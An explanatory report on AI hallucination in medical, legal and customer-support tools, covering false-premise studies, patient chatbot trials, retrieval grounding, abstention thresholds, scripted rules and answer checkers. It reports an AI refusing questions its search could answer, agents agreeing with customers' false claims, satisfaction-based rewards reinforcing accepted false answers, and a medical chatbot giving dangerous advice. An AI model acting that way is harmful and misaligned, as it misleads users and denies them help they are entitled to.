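A patient may misremember the name of a test, or a doctor may copy a wrong diagnosis from an old note. To test how models handle such errors, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. They counted it as a hallucination if a model elaborated on the invented detail, for instance by explaining what the imaginary test result meant.

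Across 5,400 answers from six models, hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82% depending on the model and settings. The average was 66% with ordinary instructions and 44% with a prompt designed to reduce hallucinations. GPT-4o did best, and that prompt lowered its rate from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero made no significant difference. That makes sense if the model is following a false premise, because less random wording doesn't correct it.

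In *New Model, Old Risks* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs without a warning, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. Adding one cautionary prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%. The model could evidently recognise most of the inventions, but usually didn't act on that unless it was told to be careful.

A patient who uses a general chatbot will not normally add such a warning, but a company that builds a health assistant can include one in the instructions it sends with every question. The company should also test whether the warning makes the model dismiss real but rare conditions, because a model that dismissed every unfamiliar term would score perfectly on a test where all the unfamiliar terms were fake.

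The 82% is the highest rate in a test where every case contained a planted false detail, so it does not mean that 82% of ordinary medical answers contain a hallucination. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (2026), a review of such tests, classes this one as unlike real use because it relies on intentional misrepresentation. That criticism of the rate is fair, but false details also reach models by accident. If an ambient scribe records an allergy that the patient does not have, a tool that later reads the record will receive a false premise.

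Some hallucinations are more dangerous than others. A dentist who looks for a made-up article loses a few minutes, but one who follows a made-up treatment protocol may injure a patient. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, point out that a plain hallucination rate counts both errors equally. They audited five models on 100 orthodontic questions, 45 of which named something that does not exist, and sorted the errors by what a clinician might do as a result.

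### Members of the public

Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine facing medical scenarios at home. Each person had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions that had influenced the choice. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

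The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a chatbot. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do; about 43% of all responses were correct, and the wrong ones tended to understate the urgency. On their own, the models had chosen the right action in 56.3% of cases, so they were far less reliable at this than at naming conditions.

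Much of the information disappeared during the conversation. The table shows how often each model mentioned at least one relevant condition.

| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants often left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the missing symptoms came up later in only seven of those. Participants also lost information when they wrote their final answers, fewer than 34.5% of which named a relevant condition. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

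The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model recommended that a user in Britain call an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency line. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

These failures would have been hard to predict from tests without human participants. The models' scores on medical exam questions had little relation to how well people did when using the models. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models that played patients, and these simulated patients did better than real people and varied less. A vendor that tests a health chatbot only on exam questions or simulated patients may overestimate how much it helps.

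The study may understate how well AI assistants do in practice. Participants read about an illness rather than having one, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully or add details that a written scenario lacks. The three models also date from 2024. A newer one might ask better questions before it answers, but its score on complete written cases can't show whether it does. Ranji, one of NOHARM's authors, comments on this study and the ChatGPT Health test in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*. He expects models to improve, but he considers real triage the decisive test and thinks human clinicians are still better at it.

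### Doctors with an AI assistant

Doctors should be better than the public at describing a case and judging the reply. Wu and colleagues tested this in April 2026 with 101 American generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six of the NOHARM cases, in an order that varied between physicians: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked.

The researchers did not compare the plans by their rate of severe errors. They used a score that combines precision, the share of recommended actions that the experts considered appropriate, with recall, the share of appropriate actions that the plan included:

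score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Both shares are weighted by harm, so an action linked to severe harm counts 24 times as much as one linked to mild harm, and an action linked to moderate harm counts eight times as much. Suppose a case has one appropriate action of each kind. Recall is 25/33, or 76%, for a plan that omits only the moderate-harm action, and 9/33, or 27%, for a plan that omits only the severe-harm action. If neither plan recommends anything inappropriate, their scores are 0.86 and 0.43.

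Physicians scored higher with access to AI than without it, but still lower than leading models working alone. When they used GPT-5.4, they averaged only 1.8 exchanges per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. The physicians and the model made different mistakes, so plans that included everything the model suggested would have scored higher than both the plans the physicians wrote and the answers GPT-5.4 gave them.

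This looks like the problem Bean and colleagues found, although the physicians were trained to recognise good advice. Some physicians may have left out a suggestion because it seemed too obvious to write down. The strict judge would count that as an omission, even though the patient might still receive the right care. The trial measured written plans for cases on a screen, so it could not show what happened to patients.

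Evidence from working clinics is more favourable. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. The tool, built on GPT-4o, checked clinicians' records and decisions for possible mistakes during the visit. Independent physicians who reviewed visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

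Those are relative reductions, so a clinician who would have made 100 treatment errors would make about 87. The reviewers judged visits from the records, so better note-taking could look like better care. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study. The clinics also worked to get clinicians to use the tool, so a hospital that only installs one should not expect the same benefit.

AI Consult also had an easier task than a patient-facing chatbot. A trained clinician had already questioned and examined the patient, and the tool alerted the clinician only when it detected a possible problem. The clinician could ignore false alarms. The Kenyan results are good evidence for using a model as a second check on a clinician, but they provide little evidence about a patient who asks a chatbot for advice alone at home.

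### OpenEvidence and its rivals

OpenEvidence estimates that about 40% of US physicians use its AI tool for clinicians. Independent comparisons have produced conflicting results on whether this and similar tools outperform general models.

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. That version compared two clinical reference tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general-purpose models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The gap was wider on HealthBench, a set of open-ended medical conversations that OpenAI created, where GPT scored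 88.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%.

Both sets of questions are public, so the general models may have seen the answers during training. Language models also graded the answers. A reviewer of the first version found "fundamental flaws" in the design, according to the peer-review file for *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, 2026). In response to the reviewers, the researchers added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three doctors graded each answer without knowing which system had written it, and the general models again did better.

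Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that two outside experts found this last comparison the most convincing part of the study. One of them, the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, noted that overall rankings favour general models because those models write more fluently. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging that the researchers had wanted access to its software for a competing product and published the paper after the company refused. The senior researcher, Eric Oermann, stands by the results and says the team disclosed its relevant interests.

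A later preprint found that OpenEvidence outperformed the general models. But the company helped design and carry out the data collection, and it paid the physicians who graded the answers, so this is not an independent test either.

NOHARM is better evidence in favour of specialised tools, because its researchers had no product in the test, though some consult for AI companies. As a group, its four clinical tools outperformed the four best general models, whichever prompt the researchers used. This may conflict with the findings of Vishwanath and colleagues because the tasks differed. An exam question has one correct answer, while a NOHARM answer scores higher if its plan covers everything important. For a subset of cases, the researchers also typed the questions into the products by hand, and the scores were lower than through the automated connection used for the main test. Product updates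 may explain part of the difference, because the tests took place in different months, but doctors normally type questions by hand too.

Vendors have used NOHARM in their marketing. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) announces that its tool ranks first, ahead of OpenEvidence, Doximity and Glass Health. The NOHARM paper found no statistically significant difference in severe errors among the four clinical tools, so ranking first on that measure could be due to chance. OpenEvidence (2026) instead advertised that physicians in the trial chose it more often than all other outside chatbots combined, which measures popularity rather than accuracy.

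On urgent cases, OpenEvidence seems to err in a safer direction than ChatGPT Health did. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined its triage recommendations and found that they leaned toward caution. Such caution can send people to a crowded emergency department unnecessarily, but it is less likely to leave someone with ketoacidosis at home.

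Links to published studies are one of the main attractions of these tools because they let doctors check a claim before acting on it. NOHARM did not assess these links, so a tool could do well in that test while citing an article that does not support its advice. Doctors asking about a field outside their own, as many OpenEvidence users do, would have particular reason to read the cited article.

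## How do vendors try to keep false answers from being written?

A link to a source helps a careful reader catch a false answer. Vendors also try to stop the model from writing one. They restrict it to approved documents, let it decline or hand over a question, train it on support conversations, use fixed rules for some decisions, and keep those documents up to date.

### Answering only from approved documents

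Vendors usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and instruct the model to answer only from the company's own documents. According to Fin's *AI engineered for precision, speed, and reliability*, every answer from Intercom's agent is "grounded in your knowledge base, not inferred from general training data". Intercom built its own models for search and ranking, and the search matches passages by meaning as well as by keywords.

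Intercom's researchers write in Fin's *An Actor-Critic Approach to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) that RAG does not eliminate hallucinations, and that models tend to treat the retrieved passages as complete. In one example, a customer asked whether connecting two products cost extra. The passages did not mention a fee, and the model replied that there was none. In a similar case from *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), a system was asked how much a company had raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. It answered that the company had raised nothing, because the passages covered 2018 without mentioning financing. A shop's agent could likewise promise free return postage because the returns page does not mention a charge.

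The best-known independent test of document grounding comes from law. In 2023 and 2024, LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. For *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 legal questions to three of the companies' products between March and May 2024. The researchers registered the questions in advance so they could not pick them to suit the results. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

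| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17–18% |

GPT-4, working without documents, hallucinated more often than any of the grounded tools, so grounding probably helped, but not enough to justify the advertising. LexisNexis could defend its slogan only in the narrow sense that its links led to real documents. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case by another judge.

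The researchers also compared the answers with the documents each product had retrieved. Poor search contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw, where reasoning errors contributed to 61%. One of these Westlaw answers included the false claim that a court had recognised players' rights to digital content in the game Second Life. The retrieved passage described an announcement by the defendant, so better search would not have prevented the error. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, which gave them more chances to include a false statement.

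These rates do not apply to support agents. The questions were deliberately hard, and the products date from early 2024. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test.

A newer test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), put 200 questions to three specialised legal products and ChatGPT in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had written them. The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, though they cited better sources. Vendors could withdraw before publication, so the published results may overstate the industry's performance.

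In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested tools that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for comparing laws across US states. On 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and LexisNexis's 64%. An ordinary RAG system had scored 66%, and answering yes every time would have scored 50%. The commercial scores may be somewhat too low. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut the background to each question. The government survey they used as an answer key also had gaps, which they corrected for only when scoring their own tool, STARA.

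A third test shows how much results depend on the combination of search method and model. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compared eight systems built from two search methods and four language models. The share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim ranged from 8.3% to 48.3%. On questions about European data-protection law, GPT-5 had a rate of 20.1% with keyword search and 36.2% with a search that matches meaning. GPT-4 had a rate of 30.9% with keyword search and 20.1% with the search that matches meaning. Matching on meaning therefore does not guarantee safer answers, and a company that changes its model should test the whole system again.

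Most support questions are simpler than legal ones. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) reports that 4.8–6.2% of answers from its simpler RAG setups contained hallucinations in LinkedIn's own simulations.

### Declining to answer

An assistant with a confidence threshold answers only if a score exceeds a set value. The score might come from the model's own probabilities, from how well the retrieved passages match the question, or from whether repeated answers agree. A higher threshold blocks more false answers but also more true ones.

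Suppose a shop's agent receives 1,000 questions. It would answer 98% of the 600 easy ones correctly, 90% of the 300 harder ones and 50% of the 100 obscure ones. If its scores separate the three groups perfectly, the shop can choose between these results:

| Questions the agent answers | Passed to staff | Wrong answers | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0 | 92 | 9.2% |
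| Easy and harder (900) | 100 | 42 | 4.7% |
| Easy only (600) | 400 | 12 | 2.0% |

Handing over the obscure questions prevents one wrong answer for every two handovers, but handing over the harder ones as well prevents only one for every ten additional handovers. The additional handovers may be worthwhile for questions about refunds but not for questions about shoe care. Real scores overlap, so the trade-off in practice is worse than in this example.

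To set a threshold, a company needs a sample of questions with checked answers. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) surveys conformal methods, which use such a sample to choose a threshold that should keep errors below a stated limit. The limit holds only if later questions resemble the sample, and a new product or policy can change what customers ask. The sample should also include on-topic questions that the documents do not answer. A shoe shop's agent can easily decline to give a recipe, but a question about resoling boots is harder to decline because the search will return plenty of text about boots.

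Some systems decline when they should answer. In pilot runs described in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a third of the failures of one vendor's product were cases where it refused to answer even though the search had found the answer. A system that often refuses can still hallucinate when it does answer. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of the Stanford questions, and nearly half of its other answers contained a hallucination.

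Declining to answer carries a further risk in medicine. The NOHARM test found that no advice can be worse than imperfect advice, so a health assistant that can't answer should still tell the patient whom to contact and how soon.

### Passing the question to a person

By default, Fin hands a conversation over to a person when the customer asks for one, seems very frustrated or angry, or gets stuck in a loop. These triggers work best when the customer already knows that something is wrong. A customer who believes a false refund date is unlikely to set them off.

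Rules based on data avoid this weakness. A shop can send all questions about orders above a certain value to its staff, and Intercom states that Fin then does not answer them. For other conversations, a separate model called a router reads the exchange and the shop's written guidelines, then hands the conversation to staff, offers to do so, or lets Fin continue. Intercom reports that the router is over 98% accurate. That figure measures only the handover decision, so Fin can still give a false answer in a conversation that the router was right to leave with it.

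### Payment per resolved conversation

Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation that Fin resolves. A conversation counts as resolved if Fin gives an actual answer and the customer either confirms that it helped or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom therefore earns 99 cents from a false answer that the customer believes, but nothing when Fin says "I don't know". The fee rewards guessing, just as the tests that give no credit for abstaining do.

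The shop's interests are different. Suppose a reply from its staff costs $5 and a false refund promise costs $100. If the agent's answer has probability p of being correct, using it costs the shop an average of

$0.99 + $100 × (1 − p)

This is less than $5 only if p is above about 96%. A vendor that considered only the fee for that conversation would gain from answering at any level of confidence.

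Several things weaken this incentive. Intercom also charges for a handover when the shop has set up a procedure to end in one. A customer who notices the error can ask for more help, which cancels the resolution. A vendor whose agent keeps misleading people will also lose clients. The fee structure does not show that Intercom lowers its thresholds to earn more. Some buyers also prefer fewer handovers and write rules that forbid them. Intercom's *Smarter handling of "don't escalate" routing rules* (2026) announced in February that Fin would follow such rules more reliably.

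### Models trained on support conversations

Fin used to write its answers with general models, first versions of GPT and later Claude Sonnet 4.0. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* describes their replacement, a model trained for customer service. Intercom started with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and trained it further on support data. According to VentureBeat, this included reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward, and the reward depended on whether conversations ended in a resolution.

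Such training can teach a model to ask for missing details, follow a company's policies and recognise when it should not answer. It is a poor way to store each shop's refund period, which may change, so Apex still needs the right returns page to answer a question about refunds.

Intercom says the current version, Apex 2.0, produces 16.5% fewer hallucinations than Apex 1.0, but it's unclear from this relative figure how often either version hallucinates. Outsiders would struggle to check how much the training helped, because Intercom has declined to name the model it started from and companies can use Apex only through Fin.

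If training rewards every conversation that a customer leaves without complaint, it can reinforce false answers that customers accept. Intercom says it also trains Apex to minimise hallucination, which should counteract this if the training penalises unsupported claims strongly enough.

Past conversations are an imperfect guide even when people wrote the replies, because an employee may have been wrong or may have known something that no document contains. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) addresses this problem in a support model trained on 4,270 past conversations. A program called Walker compares the claims in the employees' replies with the available evidence and labels how well the evidence supports them. The developers aim to automate more of the work while keeping critical errors below 5% of the conversation segments that people review.

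Evidence from other fields does not settle whether specialised models hallucinate less. The specialised legal products in the Vals AI test were no more accurate than ChatGPT, and comparisons between clinicians' tools and general models have had conflicting results. Specialised products usually also use different documents and instructions from general ones, so these tests can't isolate the effect of specialised training.

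### Fixed rules for steps that must not vary

Salesforce takes some decisions in its support agent, Agentforce, away from the language model. According to Salesforce's *A Practical Guide to Reliable AI Agents That Work*, the company's Agent Script turns instructions containing words such as "always", "before" and "never" into program code. The model interprets the customer's message and writes the reply. The code carries out the critical steps in a set order and, given the same data, always reaches the same result.

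For the refund question, the model would recognise that the customer wants her money back and identify the order. The code would then look up the delivery date and apply the shop's rule:

- up to 30 days after delivery, offer a refund
- from 31 to 60 days, offer an exchange
- after 60 days, offer neither

The boots arrived 35 days ago, so the code selects an exchange, even if the customer insists that she has 60 days to get a refund. The model can still pick the wrong order, mistake an exchange request for a refund request, or misstate the result in its reply. The shop can prevent the last error by using fixed wording for the decision.

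Salesforce's growing use of such rules led to a public argument about whether the company still trusted language models. In December 2025, The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes worked better when it relied less on these models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing: "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago." She blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions. Salesforce also had trouble with "drift", in which an agent loses track of its task after a distracting question.

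A Salesforce spokesperson denied that the company was retreating from language models and said it was using them more deliberately. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that the models were "a remarkable technology", but that Salesforce had held from the start that "the LLM alone is not sufficient". He added that "90% consistency is not okay" in finance or healthcare. Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up — and Learned to Play by the Rules* (2025) likewise presents fixed logic as a step forward.

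Both sides agree that language models don't follow complicated procedures reliably, and they disagree mostly about whether confidence fell. Salesforce admits in its guide that its first agents sometimes misbehaved despite detailed instructions. *Less Hallucinations, More Trust* reports that in the company's simulated test of business tasks, agents chose and ran the right software functions less than 65% of the time. These admissions are more credible than most vendor statements because they concern Salesforce's own products, though the company also sells the remedy.

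Rules can also be too rigid. Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes how the company's own service agent began recommending competitors' software to customers. Salesforce told it never to mention another company's product, but then the agent could no longer explain how to connect Salesforce to tools that customers already owned. The company replaced the ban with an instruction to serve the customer's interests while acting as a Salesforce employee, which left the model to decide when to mention other products. Fixed rules work better for questions with a definite answer, such as whether an order qualifies for a refund, than for questions that need judgement.

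A script also covers only situations someone has foreseen. Cursor could have scripted its refund rules, but it would not have scripted an answer about a log-out bug it had not yet discovered.

### Keeping the documents current

An agent that follows its documents perfectly will repeat any mistakes in them. Salesforce acknowledges that a model can cite a policy in detail without detecting that it is out of date. A ranking step like the one Fin describes can rank old pages lower only if the software has some sign of their age, and the date of the last edit can mislead. If an employee fixed a typo on the old returns page yesterday, that page may look newer than the one that replaced it.

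A safer system gives each policy a version number, start and end dates, and a person responsible for it, and searches only the version in force. Deleting old versions can cause a different error, because a customer who bought boots under the 60-day policy may still be entitled to its terms. The shop should keep the old version, clearly labelled, for those orders.

Removing a page from the help centre's menu doesn't necessarily remove it from the agent's search. Fin also searches resolved conversations, so it could still find last year's reply about a 60-day refund after the page that reply was based on has been removed from the search. A shop that changes its policy needs to remove conversations that mention the old one too.

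Westlaw, one of the products in the Stanford test, puts a red flag on cases that courts have overruled at least in part. Magesh and colleagues found no citations to flagged cases in the answers they graded, but some answers repeated statements from overruled cases without naming them. They suspect that the product writes the text first and then adds citations, leaving out the flagged cases. That would hide the source of the claims that most need checking. A shop would do better to remove outdated passages before they reach the model than to use labels only to filter citations.

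Software may be able to detect when two current pages contradict each other, but someone with authority over the policy has to resolve the conflict. Failed answers can help locate problems. Walker sorts the claims it can't verify into missing knowledge, missing customer data and gaps in the servicing rules. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026), a case study in customer support, scores the answer and the evidence separately. Poor evidence suggests a problem with the documents or the search, while a poor answer from good evidence suggests a problem with the agent. The system it describes also uses generated summaries to find articles, but a validation program accepts only the original articles as evidence, so an error in a summary can lead the search to the wrong article but can't be the source of an answer.

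Preparing documents better may also improve the answers. STARA, the tool built by researchers, attaches definitions and cross-references to each legal provision before the model reads it. It scored 83% on the unemployment-insurance questions, compared with 66% for ordinary RAG, although the two systems also differed in other ways.

### Which method would stop which refund error?

| Error | Best defence | Why it can get past other methods |
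|---|---|---|
| The agent has the current page but offers refunds for 90 days | A script that calculates eligibility | The search has already supplied the right document |
| The search finds only the old page, and the agent offers a refund until day 60 | Removing the old page from the search | The answer matches its source, and the model may be highly confident |
| The search finds both returns pages | Resolving the conflict, and declining to answer until then | The model may pick one page without mentioning the other |
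| The customer says she has 60 days, and the agent agrees | A script that checks the delivery date | A model trained on satisfied customers may learn to agree with them |
| The courier damaged the boots, and no page covers this | Declining and passing the question to staff | There is no rule to retrieve or put in a script |

Specialised training might reduce several of these errors, but it isn't the best defence against any of them. A script is the strongest protection for the refund decision, as long as its numbers are right. If the shop shortens the refund period to 21 days and updates the returns page but forgets the script, every customer who asks between day 22 and day 30 will get the same wrong answer. Having the page and the script read the number from one place would prevent that.

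## Can software catch a false answer before it is sent?

Some false answers still get past approved documents, thresholds and scripts, so vendors also check the finished text. Some checks compare the answer with its source. Others generate the answer several times to see whether its meaning changes. A third kind tests the answer against a policy written in formal logic.

### The price of false alarms

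Suppose an assistant writes 10,000 answers, of which 2% are false, and a check has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | False answers (200) | True answers (9,800) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 180 | 490 |
| Sent | 20 | 9,310 |

The share of sent answers that are false falls from 2% to about 0.2%. But nearly three-quarters of the blocked answers are true, because true answers outnumber false ones 49 to 1 and even a small error rate on them blocks many.

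If staff handle all 670 blocked answers at $5 each, the bill is $3,350, or about $19 for each false answer stopped. That is worth paying if the false answers are mostly refund promises that cost the shop $100 each, but not if most are about shoe care. The check also becomes harder to justify as the assistant improves. If only 0.2% of the answers are false, the same check stops 18 false answers and blocks 499 true ones, so each false answer stopped costs about $144.

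A vendor that publishes only its check's sensitivity, the share of false answers it catches, leaves out how often the check flags correct answers by mistake. A buyer also needs the specificity, the share of correct answers the check lets through, and an estimate of how many answers are false to begin with.

### Testing each claim against the source

A claim checker splits an answer into separate factual claims, because one answer can mix true and false ones. It then looks for relevant passages in the source and scores how well they support each claim. Any claim that scores below a threshold counts as unsupported.

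The scoring model can be a trained classifier or an LLM judge. *HalluScan* (2026) explains that many classifiers come from research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. If the returns page does not mention postage, the claim "return postage is free" counts as neither, or "neutral", so a checker that blocks only contradictions would let it through.

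*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared a claim checker with human labels in RAGTruth, a collection of AI answers in which people have marked the unsupported passages. The checker, an open language model called Qwen-2.5-32B, estimated the probability that the source supported each claim. It flagged 1,035 of the 1,206 claims that overlapped a marked passage, a sensitivity of 86%. It also flagged 1,549 of the 5,715 other claims, so its specificity was only 73%.

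About 40% of the checker's flags were correct, but this figure makes the checker look more reliable than it is. The claims came from answers that another detector had already marked as suspicious, and 17% of those claims were unsupported. If only 2% had been unsupported, about 6% of the flags would have been correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

A long answer is also more likely to trigger a false alarm. If each of nine sound claims has a 27% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.73⁹, or about 94%. In the study, the checker flagged 83.5% of the answers that human reviewers had marked as clean. Some of those flags may point to errors that the reviewers missed.

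Other checkers have agreed more closely with people. Fox and colleagues' audit of three scribes cites a study in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements in summaries of hospital stays. For customer support, *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hallucination judge trained at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. People reviewed the responses it flagged, and the team used its false alarms as difficult examples for further training. The judge matched human labels in 82.6% of cases.

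Neither percentage separates missed errors from false alarms. If 2% of answers are false, a program that approves every answer is 98% accurate, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a check is useful.

ByteDance also used its judge to reward a support model during training. In the final round, the hallucination rate on the company's test fell from 38.6% to 19.7%, but the test used the same detection method. Neither figure would include errors the judge can't detect, and the training doesn't discourage those errors.

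### Repairing an answer

Software can also try to correct a faulty answer. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three methods on 916 answers that their detector had flagged. The simplest deleted every claim that the checker marked as unsupported. The second tried to replace the claim with text from the source, and deleted it if no replacement passed a further check. The third used a language model to rewrite the claim, and fell back on source text or deletion if the rewrite failed.

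One answer about a criminal case stated that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the possible 15-year prison term but not the date. Deleting the unsupported claim removed both details, because the software had treated them as one claim. Rewriting it kept the supported part as "She could face 15 years in prison."

Three LLM judges then assessed the whole answers before and after repair. The table shows how far each repair reduced the share of answers that a judge considered hallucinatory, in percentage points. (The middle row follows by subtraction from the published differences.)

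| Repair | Claims kept | Qwen judge | Llama judge | Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 62.0% | 39.2 | 26.1 | 4.3 |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 31.7 | 22.3 | 2.8 |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 28.4 | 20.9 | 1.5 |

The same rewrites cut hallucination by 28, 21 or 1.5 points, depending on the judge. Gemma found hallucinations in almost everything, including 97.7% of the answers that people had marked as clean, so it could record little improvement. The Qwen judge was the same model as the claim checker, so it probably tended to approve text after the checker had removed the claims it rejected. All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, which makes the order more credible than the size of any reduction. A vendor that advertises such a reduction should name the judge and show how often it agrees with people.

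Deletion ranked first partly because an empty answer contains no hallucinations and the study did not measure whether the repaired answers were still useful. If a shop's software deletes a true statement that returned boots must be unworn, the score improves even though the answer now omits a return condition. Replacement can also produce a worse answer. In a restaurant description, the software replaced an unsupported claim about the ambiance with a sentence from the source about the menu being "too scattered and overwhelming", which did not address the same point.

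### Abridge's detector for medical notes

Abridge, which sells an ambient scribe, uses a similar process. Its own account, *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, describes a language model that checks each claim in a draft note against the transcript and information from the patient's record. The company trained the model on more than 50,000 examples, some from public collections and others from clinical conversations and notes.

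The detector rates how well the evidence supports a claim, on a five-level scale from directly supported to contradicted, and explains its reasoning. For example, if a doctor discusses continuing metformin and monitoring HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, a note that mentions diabetes is a reasonable inference, even though nobody said the word. Abridge also grades unsupported claims as minimal, moderate or major according to the harm they might do.

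A second system then corrects the claim, deletes it or dismisses the warning as a false alarm. In Abridge's example, a patient says he takes Prozac for depression, then corrects himself and says the drug is Lexapro. The draft records Prozac, and the software changes it before the doctor sees the note. Abridge still requires the doctor to review every note.

Abridge reports that its detector caught 97% of the unsupported claims in its own internal test set of more than 10,000 realistic encounters, while GPT-4o caught 82%. It gives no false-alarm rate. If a note had 30 correct claims and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of them, it would flag one or two on average, and the second system would have to leave those unchanged.

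The test set included claims that Abridge had altered to make them unsupported. These errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones its scribe makes on its own. The 97% figure measures detection, so it does not show how often the correction was right. The detector would also miss most errors already in the transcript. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer general model might narrow the gap.

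### Asking the same question again

If a support agent's search finds nothing useful, there may be no document to check its answer against. Software can instead measure semantic entropy to look for signs of guessing. It generates several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning and measures how evenly the answers are spread across the groups. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) gives the example of "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think", which belong in the same group when the question is about the capital of France. A natural language inference model usually does the grouping by testing whether two answers entail each other.

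If pᵢ is the share of probability in group i, the entropy is

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

For example, a customer asks where her refund will go if she paid with a gift card. The assistant generates ten answers, of which five are a new gift card, three a bank transfer and two store credit. The entropy is about 1.03, calculated with natural logarithms and equal weight for each of the ten answers. It would be zero if all ten agreed and about 2.3 if every answer were different. The shop could withhold an answer whenever the entropy exceeds a threshold.

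This method can catch confabulations in the narrow sense, but not a mistake that the model repeats. If the search returns only the shop's old returns page, all ten answers may offer a refund until day 60, and the entropy will be zero. *SAC3* (2023) gives an early example, in which ChatGPT consistently gave the wrong answer when asked whether pi is smaller than 3.2.

Better models may not solve this. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that as models grow, errors that vary between samples become much rarer, while errors that a model repeats in every sample stay about as common or increase. All four types of detection method in the study performed poorly on the repeated errors. But different models often repeat different mistakes, and adding evidence from a second model's internal signals improved detection.

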